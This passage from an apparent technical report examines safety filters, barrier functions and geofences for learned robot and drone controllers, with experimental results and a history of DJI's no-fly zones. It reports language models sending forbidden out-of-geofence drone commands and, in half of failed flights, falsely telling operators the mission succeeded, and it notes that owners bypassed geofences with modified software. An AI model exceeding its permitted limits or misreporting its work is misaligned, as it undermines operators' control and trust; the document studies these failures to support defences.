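Suppose a robot is at distance d from a wall and moving towards it at speed v, with brakes that can decelerate it at up to a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it is safe while v² is at most 2ad. With a = 2 m/s² and d = 1 m, the limit is 2 m/s. If the robot is moving faster than that, no command can prevent a collision, even though it has not hit anything yet.

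The function h must therefore include speed as well as distance. A natural choice is h = d − v²/2a, the distance that would be left if the robot braked to a stop. If u is the robot's acceleration towards the wall, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/a), and the barrier condition becomes u ≤ a(αh/v − 1). The table shows the result for a robot moving at 2 m/s, with α = 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | Spare distance, h | Highest permitted acceleration |
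|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² |

If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² two metres from the wall, the filter replaces it with braking at 1 m/s². If the controller is already braking at 1.5 m/s², the filter does nothing. If α were halved, a robot at this speed would start to slow five metres from the wall instead of three. A smaller α therefore makes braking smoother but loses more time.

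Now suppose the robot's position estimate is off by 0.2 metres, so it measures one metre to the wall when the true distance is 0.8. Braking from 2 m/s, it would stop 0.2 metres too far. A delay of 0.1 seconds before the brakes act adds another 0.2 metres, because the robot covers that distance at full speed. With both errors, it would stop 0.4 metres past the line, or hit a real wall at about 1.3 m/s.

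An engineer who knows the size of both errors can allow for them by requiring v²/2a + 0.1v + 0.2 to be at most 1 metre, which lowers the speed limit from 2 to 1.6 m/s. The proof then holds again, as long as neither error exceeds the size allowed for.

### Why optimised behaviour ends up at the boundary

Margins matter more for a learned controller than for most human operators, because training can push the machine towards the limit and keep it there. Suppose a camera drone receives more reward the closer it flies to a stadium, and a geofence keeps it 500 metres away. The permitted point with the most reward is then on the fence. If reward were highest 800 metres away, training would not push the drone towards the fence.

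*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for limits on expected cost. If every controller with the highest possible reward exceeds the limit, then every best permitted controller has an expected cost exactly at the limit. To see why, suppose the limit is 10, a permitted controller earns a reward of 50 at a cost of 8, and the best unrestricted controller earns 100 at a cost of 18. A mixture of 80% the first and 20% the second earns 60 at a cost of exactly 10, so the first cannot be the best permitted controller.

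That budget is an average over many runs, so the theorem does not show that a robot will end up at a particular point, but it does show that the incentive remains when an average limit replaces a fixed boundary. A robot can also meet an average limit while committing rare, serious violations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that limits on expected cost cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe, and that a machine still needs a separate check on each one.

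Real training does not always reach the optimum. Fan and colleagues report that standard methods often settle inside the limit, and they designed theirs to move the controller onto it. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that training often becomes unstable near the limit, so they added a penalty that grows as the controller approaches it. Better optimisers will tend to use whatever margin a developer leaves, unless the developer also penalises closeness to the limit.

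A machine that stays at the boundary is highly sensitive to position error. Suppose it keeps its measured position exactly at the edge of a safety margin, and its true position differs from this by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres.

| Margin inside the line | Share of time over the line | Time over the line per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 0.1 m | 16% | 9.5 minutes |
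| 0.2 m | 2.3% | 82 seconds |
| 0.3 m | 0.13% | 5 seconds |

Even with no margin, a human pilot who flew at the line for only one minute of that hour would be over it for about 30 seconds. Violation rates measured with human pilots may therefore understate the rate for an optimised controller with the same sensors. The table may also understate the risk of violations by drones near buildings, where reflected satellite signals cause large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts.

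### What the proofs assume

The three designs rely on much the same assumptions in different ways.

| Assumption | Simplex | Shield | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position | The module must switch in time | The machine must be in the state that the model shows | The filter calculates h from it |
| Correct model | Predicts where the backup will take the machine | Lists where each action can lead | Gives the rate at which h changes |
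| Enough braking force | The backup must be able to stop or turn | Every permitted state needs a safe action | Some available command must meet the condition |
| Safe fallback | A separate controller | The remaining safe action | Needed if no command meets the condition |
| A limit in geometric terms | Defines when to switch | Defines the forbidden states | Defines h |

No real machine knows its exact position, because all sensors have some error. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a guarantee that uses only the estimated state. It defines a region such that if the estimate stays inside it, the true state stays inside the real limit. The method needs a reliable bound on the error, which a satellite receiver may not supply near buildings.

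*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that if the correction terms that allow for error are too large, tiny changes in the machine's state can make its commands fluctuate drastically. With weaker corrections, the machine may stray slightly outside the safe region. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the guarantee applies to a larger version of that region. Engineers can compensate by moving the original boundary inward.

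A barrier function can correct small violations. When the machine leaves the safe region, h becomes negative and the condition requires h to rise, so the filter drives the machine back, as Ames and colleagues point out. This helps if the boundary is a line on a map, but if it is a wall, the machine has already hit it. In a hardware test reported in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), a walking robot briefly left its safe region without hitting anything.

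The model of the machine can also be wrong. If a wet floor reduces the robot's braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 metres instead of 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s, so it overshoots by 33 centimetres. A better model helps. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter with an exact simulator raised safety in all eight pairings of controller and benchmark, but no robot outside a simulation has an exact simulator of its surroundings.

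Delay breaks the proof because the machine cannot recall commands already sent to the motors. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) apply the condition to the state predicted for when a new command will take effect. In the wall example, a robot 1.2 metres away and moving at 2 m/s would calculate that it will be one metre away in 0.1 seconds and send the braking command now. If the delay varies, the prediction is wrong, and the filter needs an extra margin.

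A robot may also be unable to brake hard enough. If a person steps out one metre in front of a robot moving at 2.5 m/s, the robot needs to brake at 3.1 m/s² but can manage only 2 m/s². No filter can find a safe command, because the robot is now outside the set of safe states where the proof requires it to start. Kiss and colleagues also show that a safety limit and an actuator limit can each be satisfied alone but not always together. They give engineers a test to rule out this conflict, and they demonstrated their method in a simulation of one car following another.

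A separate fallback is then essential, and some machines, such as walking humanoids, may not have a reliable one.

Some recent filters are themselves learned, because exact calculation is impractical for complicated robots. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* only approximates a perfect one, so Oh and colleagues' theorem does not fully cover it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) proves a bound on the filter's average error rate over time. A filter that makes ten decisions a second with a 1% error rate would make 360 errors an hour. Many would be harmless, because the machine can often recover, but the proof does not rule out every violation.

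People may also turn off a filter that is too cautious. A pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and they gave pilots an off switch. Hobbs and colleagues report that the switch increased pilots' trust. With a learned controller, the owner would control that switch and would have a reason to use it if the filter often stopped useful work.

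### Robots that stop and stay stopped

A proof that a machine will never cross a boundary does not show that it will finish its task, because a machine that never moves also satisfies every spatial limit in this section.

Uncertainty alone can stop a robot from moving. If the robot one metre from the wall has a position estimate that could be off by one metre, the filter blocks any movement towards the wall. In a crowd, similar errors can rule out movement in every direction.

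A robot can also get stuck even with perfect sensors. Suppose its goal lies directly behind a pillar. The controller commands the robot to go straight ahead, and the filter removes any movement into the pillar. If the robot arrives exactly head-on, the filter cancels the whole command and the robot stops. A slight sideways push can free it from a round pillar, but at a long flat barrier it can slide to the point nearest its goal and stay there.

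Mestres, Chen and colleagues analysed these unwanted resting points in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025), for a controller that would reach its goal without the filter. They proved that the points always lie on the boundary of the safe region. For a machine moving in two dimensions around a bounded obstacle, the number of points is odd under the conditions of the proof, so there is at least one. If there is only one, it is a saddle, and nearly all paths go past it. If there are three, two are saddles and the third can trap robots that arrive from the surrounding area. Choosing a different h or α for the same region does not remove the points.

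*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to machines with several limits at once. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* describes deadlock as a limitation of all filters that do not plan ahead. The usual remedy is a navigation program that plans a route around the obstacle before the filter has to act. This program does not need to be verified, because the filter still prevents collisions if the route is bad.

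How much a deadlock matters depends on the machine. A stationary cobot wastes time, but a driverless car stuck at a closed road may block an ambulance. A drone hovering at a geofence drains its battery and must eventually land. Engineers have to check that stopping is safe in each setting before they rely on it as the fallback.

### Harm that depends on meaning

Harm often depends on what an action means rather than where it happens, as with the can of compressed air on the burner. A drone can film through a bedroom window from lawful airspace. Conversely, an aircraft that is landing approaches the ground but should not pull up. Auto GCAS must not activate then, so altitude and speed alone cannot determine when it should act.

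One reply is that a filter can be useful without preventing every kind of harm. Keeping a robot two metres from people prevents it from striking them, even if it has misunderstood an instruction. *Physical AI* argues similarly for a separate mechanism that confines a general-purpose controller to a narrower set of conditions that engineers have validated. This argument for filters is good where the danger comes from being too close, as with a fast industrial arm, but weak for a household robot whose dangerous acts take place inside the permitted area.

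Filters can also enforce more than fixed boundaries. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) builds one for rules about the order and timing of events, such as "do not enter the cell until the gate has closed". Rules that require something to happen eventually are harder. A drone told to "return to base at some point" could remain able to return but never do so, so the proof needs extra assumptions that rule out endless postponement. Someone must also write each rule in terms the machine can measure, and there is no obvious way to do that for a rule such as "do not invade anyone's privacy".

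A more ambitious reply is to have a perception system identify people, tools and hot surfaces, so that the filter can enforce a suitable distance from each. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of explicit description of the surroundings for machines that use large general-purpose neural networks, with a simplex design to intervene during operation. They acknowledge that the link between sensor data and concepts is often incomplete in open environments, and they want perception systems to report "unknown" when the evidence is poor. A cautious filter could then treat an unknown object as a person, but this would not protect against a confident mistake, such as labelling a crouching worker as a delivery cart.

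## Experiments with learned robots told where not to go

A proof about a safety filter holds only while its assumptions do. Experiments show how often a robot breaks its limit when the cameras miss things and the scene is new to the controller. Most such experiments from 2025 and 2026 used vision-language-action models, which are learned controllers that produce movements from camera images and an instruction in words. Researchers put the limits into the instruction, penalised violations during training, or added a separate filter.

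The limits were mostly simple. The robot arms had to avoid touching obstacles or handling forbidden objects, so the required distance was zero, compared with 1.2 metres in the cobot example. Only the drone tests used a boundary on a map.

### Limits given in words

Vision-language-action models usually fail to follow instructions about what to avoid. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in 10 simulated scenarios with instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the task and respected the exclusion. The model π0.5 succeeded in 93% of runs when the instruction named the object to move, but in only 2.6% when it named the object to leave alone. GR00T and π0 succeeded in 1% and 15% of runs with exclusions.

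A robot that picked at random would have scored higher, since with a hamburger, fries and chips on the table it would avoid the chips two times out of three. The scores suggest that the robot goes to whatever object the instruction mentions and that the word "except" has little effect. In the test closest to a spatial limit, where the instruction excluded a destination, all three models scored zero.

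The same thing happened on a real robot arm. In five household tasks with 50 trials each, π0.5 stayed out of the excluded area and finished the job in 31 of 250 trials, none of them in the cooking task.

Li, Sun and colleagues added small layers to π0.5 and trained them to treat a "not this" instruction like one that names a permitted alternative. Success rose sharply, to 88% in simulation and 89% on the real arm, and performance on ordinary instructions changed little. The training targeted a chosen set of exclusions, and no test forbade a region that the arm might cross on its way to a permitted object.

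*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) found a similar weakness in another model, OpenVLA. In a simulated scene where ten tasks were possible, negating the instruction had no detectable effect on which task the robot carried out. Existing monitors might not catch this, because they predict whether the robot will fail at its instructed task, and a robot that skilfully does a forbidden task may show no sign of failure.

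Some benchmarks test only whether a model can recognise danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark contains questions about physical risk, and the score in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) is the share of answers that match human judgements of safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) put written rules at the start of the model's prompt. Automatically amending one set of rules raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. No robot moves in these tests, so a model could answer every question correctly and still steer an arm into a hot pan. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes supplementing the model's judgement with separate low-level systems for jobs such as collision avoidance.

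Researchers have also induced language-model-driven robots to ignore their instructions.

In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let eleven language models fly simulated drones by calling functions such as "take off" or "fly to this point". In one mission, the models were ordered to fly the drone to a point 50 kilometres away, outside its geofence. Each model received this order five times on each of two flight programs, for 110 trials in all. The models declined in 48 trials and sent the forbidden command in the other 62. A program between the model and the autopilot blocked all 62 commands, and no drone left its geofence.

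Without that program, the models themselves would have stopped fewer than half of the flights. The models could still do useful work with the fence in place. Eight of the eleven passed at least 90% of six routine missions on one flight program, and seven did so on the other, not counting a requirement to hover for a set time.

Speed is another reason to keep the fence outside the model. The models typically took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds per turn. In that time, a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 9 to 47 metres. The software fence and the other checks added about a tenth of a millisecond.

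### Penalties during training

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated mobile robot with an arm to find and pick up objects in furnished homes. The robot received a penalty of 1 for each violation, such as colliding with furniture, touching dangerous equipment or knocking over fragile things. The paper compared this training with FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of controller for task success alone.

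| Task | Average violation cost per run, FLaRe | With SafeVLA's penalty | Task success, FLaRe | With SafeVLA's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82% | 87% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91% | 93% |
| Find it and pick it up | 43.4 | about 8 | 61% | 64% |

Taken together, the cost fell by 84%, and the robot finished slightly more tasks. But it still broke the rules about twice in an average search, and the training method permits this. Ignoring a discount on later steps, it maximises the task reward subject to

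E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ b

where c₁ is the cost at step 1 and so on, E is the average over many runs, and b is the budget. Zhang and colleagues set b at 20% of the cost that FLaRe had settled at. For the search task that was 20% of 11.6, or about 2.3 violations per run, so a robot that averaged 1.9 was within its limit. A robot with 95 clean runs and five runs of 40 violations each would also be within it, because its average would be 2.

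Training enforces the budget by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. It raises λ when the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the average is under. If λ is 3 and a shortcut past a stove earns 5 points of reward but causes one violation, the robot gains 2 points overall, so training makes the shortcut more likely.

A budget of zero would still only penalize violations, not prevent them. It would raise λ, but the robot learns only from the violations that occur in training, and nothing blocks an unsafe command when it later misreads a scene. Tight budgets can also reduce success somewhat, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tried a budget of 10%.

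Zhang and colleagues report that the penalty cut the highest cost in any run to about one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. Adjusting λ during training also mattered. When they instead built the violation costs directly into FLaRe's reward, the search task had a cost of 4.8 per run and success fell to 75%.

Average cost does not show how many runs had no violations. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluated controllers on SafeVLA's tasks, with 532 runs per method, using a stricter measure. It counts a run as a safe success only if the robot finishes without a violation.

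*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a robot using an estimate of the smallest safety margin it will have at any later moment, instead of a sum of penalties. If the margins at three successive steps are 1, 1 and −0.1 metres, the average is positive, but the minimum is negative, which means a violation. Training rewards only the task while the estimate is positive, and only getting back to safety otherwise.

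Across five navigation and arm-movement settings, this method reduced the violation cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised task success by 13 percentage points. Because the finished robot runs without a filter and the safety estimate is itself learned, Tayal and Nambi report measured safety but do not guarantee that any single run will be safe.

### Filters around an existing controller

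A filter can work with a controller that was not trained for safety. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AEGIS, which is based on a control barrier function. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to get in the way. The software then locates that obstacle with a depth camera, encloses it and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids, and adjusts any command that would make the ellipsoids touch.

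The team tested AEGIS with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 tabletop tasks for a simulated Franka arm. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. The team ran each version 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. The share of runs without a collision rose from 17% to 69%, and task success rose from 58% to 68%. Avoiding collisions helped the robot finish tasks because a knocked-over obstacle could hide the object it was supposed to pick up.

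AEGIS protects only the gripper, and only from one obstacle. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a filter that covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They repeated the 1,600 SafeLIBERO runs for each method, with a stricter collision check and with AEGIS given the correct obstacle.

| π0.5 with | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
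|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23% | 49% | 18% |
| AEGIS | 73% | 68% | 54% |
| VLPSA | 91% | 56% | 52% |

VLPSA reduced collisions from 27% of runs to 9%, but the robot completed fewer tasks than with AEGIS. About the same share of runs were both safe and successful with either filter. AEGIS is better if a collision would only tip over a milk carton, because the robot completes more tasks, but near a person VLPSA's lower collision rate matters more.

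The held object accounted for much of the difference. When Wilkinson and colleagues left it out of the filter's calculations, the share of runs without a collision fell from 91% to 77%. A fixed model of the arm is therefore not enough, because a held object effectively changes the arm's shape.

*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested a crude safety filter on simulated robots that follow conversational directions through buildings, such as "go past the sofa and stop at the door". The filter blocked risky forward steps, made an escape move and then returned control to the robot's own controller. Across five controllers, it cut the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% and raised task success by 7 to 29 percentage points.

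### A penalty and a filter on the same robot

SafeVLA's 84% fall in violation cost cannot be compared directly with AEGIS's 69% collision-free rate, because the two results come from different robots, tasks and measures. *SafeDojo* (2026) made a fairer comparison by applying both methods to the same controller, a version of OpenVLA already trained on collision-free demonstrations, and testing them on SafeLIBERO. It also tested its own method, which applies a training penalty inside a video-prediction model so that the robot makes its practice mistakes in predicted video.

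The table gives averages over the 16 tasks with an obstacle near the target.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36.1% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Training penalty (SafeVLA) | 28.8% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| Training penalty in predicted video (SafeDojo) | 27.3% | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Filter (AEGIS) | 18.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |

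The filter roughly halved collisions, while SafeVLA's penalty reduced them by a fifth. But the robot finished far fewer tasks with the filter, and 53% of runs with the filter ended with neither a collision nor a finished task. This was the outcome of every filtered run of one task, which was to put a mug on a plate and a chocolate pudding beside the plate. With demonstrations alone, the robot finished that task in 38% of runs and collided in 14%.

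This contradicts the gains in task success that Hu and colleagues and Wilkinson and colleagues measured with AEGIS. One likely reason is that their underlying controller, π0.5, caused more collisions. Without a filter, their robot collided in about four runs out of five, compared with about one in three for the robot in *SafeDojo*, so preventing collisions could rescue more tasks.

Hu and colleagues identify a drawback that could then outweigh the benefit. After a detour, the arm may be in a position that rarely appeared in its training, such as unusually high above the table, and the controller may fail to resume the task. A robot trained with a penalty has practised its own detours. The theorem by Oh and colleagues covers controllers trained with the filter running, but AEGIS and VLPSA both used controllers trained without it.

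The comparison also has a conflict of interest, since *SafeDojo* tests its own method against both of the others and may have tuned it more carefully. That bias is less likely to explain why the filter prevented more collisions than the penalty, because this result went against *SafeDojo*'s own method. The filter also did better when the obstacle was in the arm's path, with collisions in 11.5% of runs, compared with 24% for SafeVLA's penalty and 26% for SafeDojo's.

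### Where the limits failed

Robots collided more often when the task took them close to the limit. In *SafeDojo*, every method in the table collided more often with an obstacle beside the target than with one further away along the path, even though the controllers had trained only on obstacles beside the target. Closeness therefore seems to have mattered more than unfamiliarity.

Wilkinson and colleagues found another sign that filtered robots work near the limits set for them. Their simulator uses simplified shapes that can extend beyond an object's surface, so it sometimes records contact between objects that are visibly apart. By the team's stricter test, 89% of recorded collisions were real without a filter but only 41% with VLPSA, which suggests that the arm often passed very close to an obstacle without touching it. The published collision rates count only the real collisions.

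The drone trials provide little evidence about how well the program works near the edge of the permitted area. The forbidden point was 50 kilometres away, and in a test on a real drone, a script requested a point 30 metres outside the fence. The program checked requested destinations against a two-dimensional boundary, so its perfect record does not show that it would stop a drone that drifted across the boundary in the wind.

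The training penalty was less effective in unfamiliar surroundings. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the simulated homes, the average violation cost rose from 1.9 to 3.1 in the search task and from 0.4 to 1.8 in the pick-up task. Success fell by only 6 and 3 percentage points, so an owner who checked only whether the robot finished its work could miss the rise in violations. Both costs were still well below FLaRe's in familiar scenes. Variety in training was important. A robot trained with the same penalty in simple one-room scenes, without the deliberately placed hazards, had a cost of 5.0 in the search task.

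A filter does not need training in a particular scene to work there, but it must detect the obstacles accurately. Hu and colleagues traced most of AEGIS's remaining collisions to obstacles that it misidentified, mislocated or measured as too small. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested learned filters whose limits are given in words, using 50 scenes for each task. Filters given the exact positions of obstacles preserved task success better than filters that used camera images, and the camera-based filters still had high collision rates on the grabbing and wiping tasks.

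Moving obstacles have had less testing. In one trial by Wilkinson and colleagues, a real Franka arm twice moved a banana to a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The filter's safety value stayed positive throughout. However, the system updated its obstacle map 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 metres per second would travel 5 centimetres between updates. The team also notes that avoiding a fast enough obstacle could require the arm to move faster than it can.

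The training penalty made an especially large difference when Zhang and colleagues gave their robots unfamiliar goals and instructions, which the robots almost never completed. FLaRe's robot kept trying and had an average violation cost of 72 per run. SafeVLA's robot usually searched cautiously for a while and then stopped, and its average was 2.2.

A filter blocks forbidden movements but doesn't change the controller's goal. In the SafeLIBERO tasks that varied the target object, π0.5 sometimes reached for the wrong object, and the VLPSA filter stopped the robot from touching it. With the filter, task success fell from 50% to 39%, but the share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 21% to 38%.

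Someone then has to notice that the robot is stuck, and the robot's own report may be wrong. In the wider set of drone trials by Ramos Silva and Burke, 124 flights failed, and in half of them the language model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded.

### From simulated tables to machines in service

Simulated tests of robots that follow directions through buildings commonly let the robot slide along whatever it hits, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the robot kept its distance from obstacles. With sliding allowed, *Successful but Unsafe* found that six published controllers made contact with obstacles in 38.5% to 56.8% of their successful runs. When obstacles blocked the robot instead, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points.

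At least one finding from simulation also held on a real arm. The model π0.5 failed to follow most "not this" instructions in both settings, and the same extra training fixed most of the problem in both. There is much less physical evidence for penalties and filters. Zhang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated their methods working on real arms but did not report violation rates.

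*SafeDojo* tested each method in 50 real trials, 10 for each of five tasks, with a box in the robot's way. The robot finished without touching the box in 5 trials after training on demonstrations alone, 8 with AEGIS, 18 with SafeVLA's penalty and 35 with SafeDojo's. WoVR, a method that trains in predicted video for task success alone, completed 33 trials but touched the box in 22 of them. These differences are large enough to suggest that training for success alone is a poor way to teach a robot to avoid things.

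These experiments are not enough to show that any of the methods is safe. If a robot completes 10 trials without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a collision, all under conditions like those in service.

The simulated collision rates need adjusting downward, because SafeLIBERO puts an obstacle in the robot's way on every run. Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks a week and meets such an obstacle in one task out of ten. At VLPSA's 9% collision rate, it would still have about nine collisions a week. That might be acceptable for a slow, padded arm sorting groceries, but not for an arm whose collisions could injure someone.

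## Drone no-fly zones from 2013 to 2025: exceptions, bypasses and withdrawal

For more than eleven years, DJI ran the most widely used geofence on camera drones. DJI (2025) dates its first zones to 2013, when consumer drones were new and there were few formal rules for flying them. No law required the zones, so the company decided where they lay, who could unlock them and, in January 2025, when to stop enforcing them in the United States. By then DJI made 70% to 80% of the drones operating in the country, according to Commercial UAV News.

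### The White House crash and its aftermath

In early 2015 the zones covered some 700 airports worldwide, according to Associated Press' *Drone maker plans software to block Washington* (2015). They did not prevent a DJI Phantom from crashing on the White House grounds on 26 January that year. The pilot, an off-duty employee of a US intelligence agency, was flying his own drone. He admitted he was intoxicated, according to Pogue's *5 Epic Drone Flying Failures*.

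Within days, DJI promised to disable its drones within 15.5 miles (25 kilometres) of downtown Washington and to add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports. The company called the software update mandatory, but Kedmey (2015) reported that owners of most DJI drones would not have to install it. A month later, DJI withdrew the Washington update because it was faulty (Siegel, 2015).

In November 2015 DJI announced a fuller system called Geospatial Environment Online, or GEO. It added prisons and power plants to the map, and it could receive temporary restrictions on flights over places such as wildfires or stadiums through the pilot's app. It also let pilots unlock some zones themselves. GEO reached DJI's main flight app in July 2016 and covered 17 countries with 860 million people, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *DJI GO App Now Includes GEO Geofencing System* (2016).

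Temporary flight restrictions alone would not have covered most wildfires. Crews bring 98% of fires under control within 24 hours, before managers ask for a restriction, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *As Wildfire Season Continues to Heat up, Interior Partners with Industry* (2016). In July 2016 the department therefore began sharing the first reported locations of fires with mapping companies, which passed them to pilots through GEO and other apps. Managers had already suspended air support five times because of drones on one fire in Utah that summer.

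### Four kinds of zone

GEO eventually had four main kinds of zone, which DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* defines.

| Zone | What the drone did | What the pilot had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Refused to take off; slowed and hovered at the edge | Apply to DJI for permission | A runway and its approaches |
| Authorization | Refused to fly by default | Unlock the zone with a verified account | A wider oval around the runway |
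| Enhanced Warning | Flew once the pilot had confirmed | Press "confirm" in the app | A further 2 kilometres around the oval |
| Warning | Flew normally | Read a message | Some controlled airspace |

Restricted and Authorization Zones were blocking zones, while the other two were warning zones. Near some airports, DJI also set Altitude Zones, which limited how high a drone could fly.

A drone that had lost its satellite signal could drift into a Restricted Zone without detecting the boundary. It landed automatically when the signal returned. Landing took it out of the path of aircraft in flight but could leave it on a runway.

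DJI also had to decide which places counted as airports. A 2012 US law required recreational pilots to give notice before flying within five miles of an "airport", but another provision listed heliports and seaplane bases separately. DJI concluded that the notice rule did not cover these sites, and pilots flying near them got at most a warning. A pilot could therefore take off beside a busy heliport without being blocked, unless another zone covered the site.

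DJI made the area within 15 miles of the centre of Washington a Restricted Zone, but made the ring from 15 to 30 miles out only an Authorization Zone. It reasoned that model aircraft clubs had long flown in this ring of about 2,120 square miles, and that the ring contained many indoor sites where a drone posed no danger to aircraft.

### The airport zones of 2018 and 2019

GEO originally drew a circle with a five-mile radius around each airport, with a smaller, stricter circle inside it. A DJI spokesman later called these "big, dumb circles" in Bloomberg Government's *Gatwick-Style Drone Chaos Could Happen Here, Absent FAA Clarity*. They restricted drones over neighbourhoods beside a runway, where aircraft seldom fly low, as strictly as over land under the flight path.

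In October 2018 DJI announced zones shaped more like a bow tie. According to DroneDJ's *DJI introduces 3D-like geofencing solution, GEO 2.0* (2018), the strictest limits applied in a rectangle 1.2 kilometres wide that extended 3 kilometres beyond each end of the runway, and weaker limits in an oval that reached 6 kilometres from the runway.

For a runway 3 kilometres long, the old circle covered about 200 square kilometres. The new oval covered about 150, including only 11 in the rectangle. But the new limits reached further than the old ones along the flight path. Altitude Zones fanned out from the rectangle to about 15 kilometres beyond the end of the runway, with a ceiling of 60 metres in the nearer part and 150 metres in the outer part. The outer ceiling placed no extra limit on pilots who obeyed the general US ceiling of 400 feet (122 metres).

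DJI began introducing these zones in the United States in November 2018 and extended them to the Asia-Pacific region in February 2019. Owners had to update both the app and the drone's software to get them, so two identical drones at the same airport could follow different maps if only one had been updated.

### Who could unlock a zone

DJI designed the zones mainly for new recreational pilots and expected commercial operators to know the rules. DJI (2015) stated that, for almost every place that might deserve a geofence, it had already met operators with permission to work there.

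The card or phone check for unlocking an Authorization Zone was quick because DJI left it to pilots to make sure they had permission to fly. DJI did not keep the card or phone details, but its verification partner could give them to investigators after an incident.

To fly in Restricted Zones, pilots had to apply to DJI, which reviewed their requests. From 2018, the company aimed to send unlocking codes within 30 minutes to professionals who had the necessary approvals. Esri, a mapping-software company whose app works with DJI drones, told its users that they had to reactivate the permission before every flight, even if they had landed only to change the battery.

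DJI's work on unlocking requests grew with the number of drones. The company handled more than a million requests in 2024 and kept staff on duty around the clock, according to the Associated Press's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports*. That is about 114 requests an hour, enough to occupy nine or ten people at all hours if each request took five minutes of a person's time. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said the applications were becoming "really hard to handle".

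Needing approval from both the FAA and DJI also delayed ordinary users. Welsh estimated that about half of the urban area of the United States lies in controlled airspace, so even a routine roof inspection could require both approvals. In an interview quoted in Videomaker's *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones*, he said firefighters sent to help in another district sometimes spent "precious minutes or hours" getting a drone unlocked.

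Wayne Baker, who works with emergency services for DJI, gave the example of a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather. DroneXL (2025) notes that the company had no documented case in which an unlocking delay caused a death. Such a case would be hard to document, because nobody can know whether a drone launched 20 minutes earlier would have found the person alive. The burden on emergency services is well documented, but there is little evidence of how much harm it did.

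### Ways around the zones

Some owners removed the limits without asking DJI. Tom Adams, who once worked on a team that protected airspace from drones, wrote in Commercial UAV News that modified software or hardware could do the same thing as an unlocking code. Welsh acknowledged that people could get around the system. Security researchers also published flaws in DJI's products. A maker can fix a published flaw with an update, but only on drones whose owners install it.

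Defendants in court cases have occasionally shown an interest in such methods. A man who admitted an illegal flight over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California had exchanged messages about using software to remove drones' height limits, according to *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*, from the US Air Force's investigations office (AFOSI). The messages show that he knew about tampering, but not that he had tampered with the drone he flew.

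People could also avoid the limit by buying another brand. By 2025, rivals such as Autel and Skydio had no comparable restrictions, according to an executive at Dedrone, which sells drone-detection systems. The American maker 3D Robotics, however, had introduced a geofencing feature in November 2015, as Leswing reported that week. If DJI made 70% to 80% of the drones in use, up to 30% had never been subject to DJI's zones.

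The zones were therefore a weak defence against a determined pilot, and DJI did not claim otherwise. Welsh said that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor". It could still stop pilots who did not know where they were, or who gave up when the motors would not start. The case for blocking depends more on how well it stopped those pilots than on whether an expert could defeat it.

### The Palisades Fire collision

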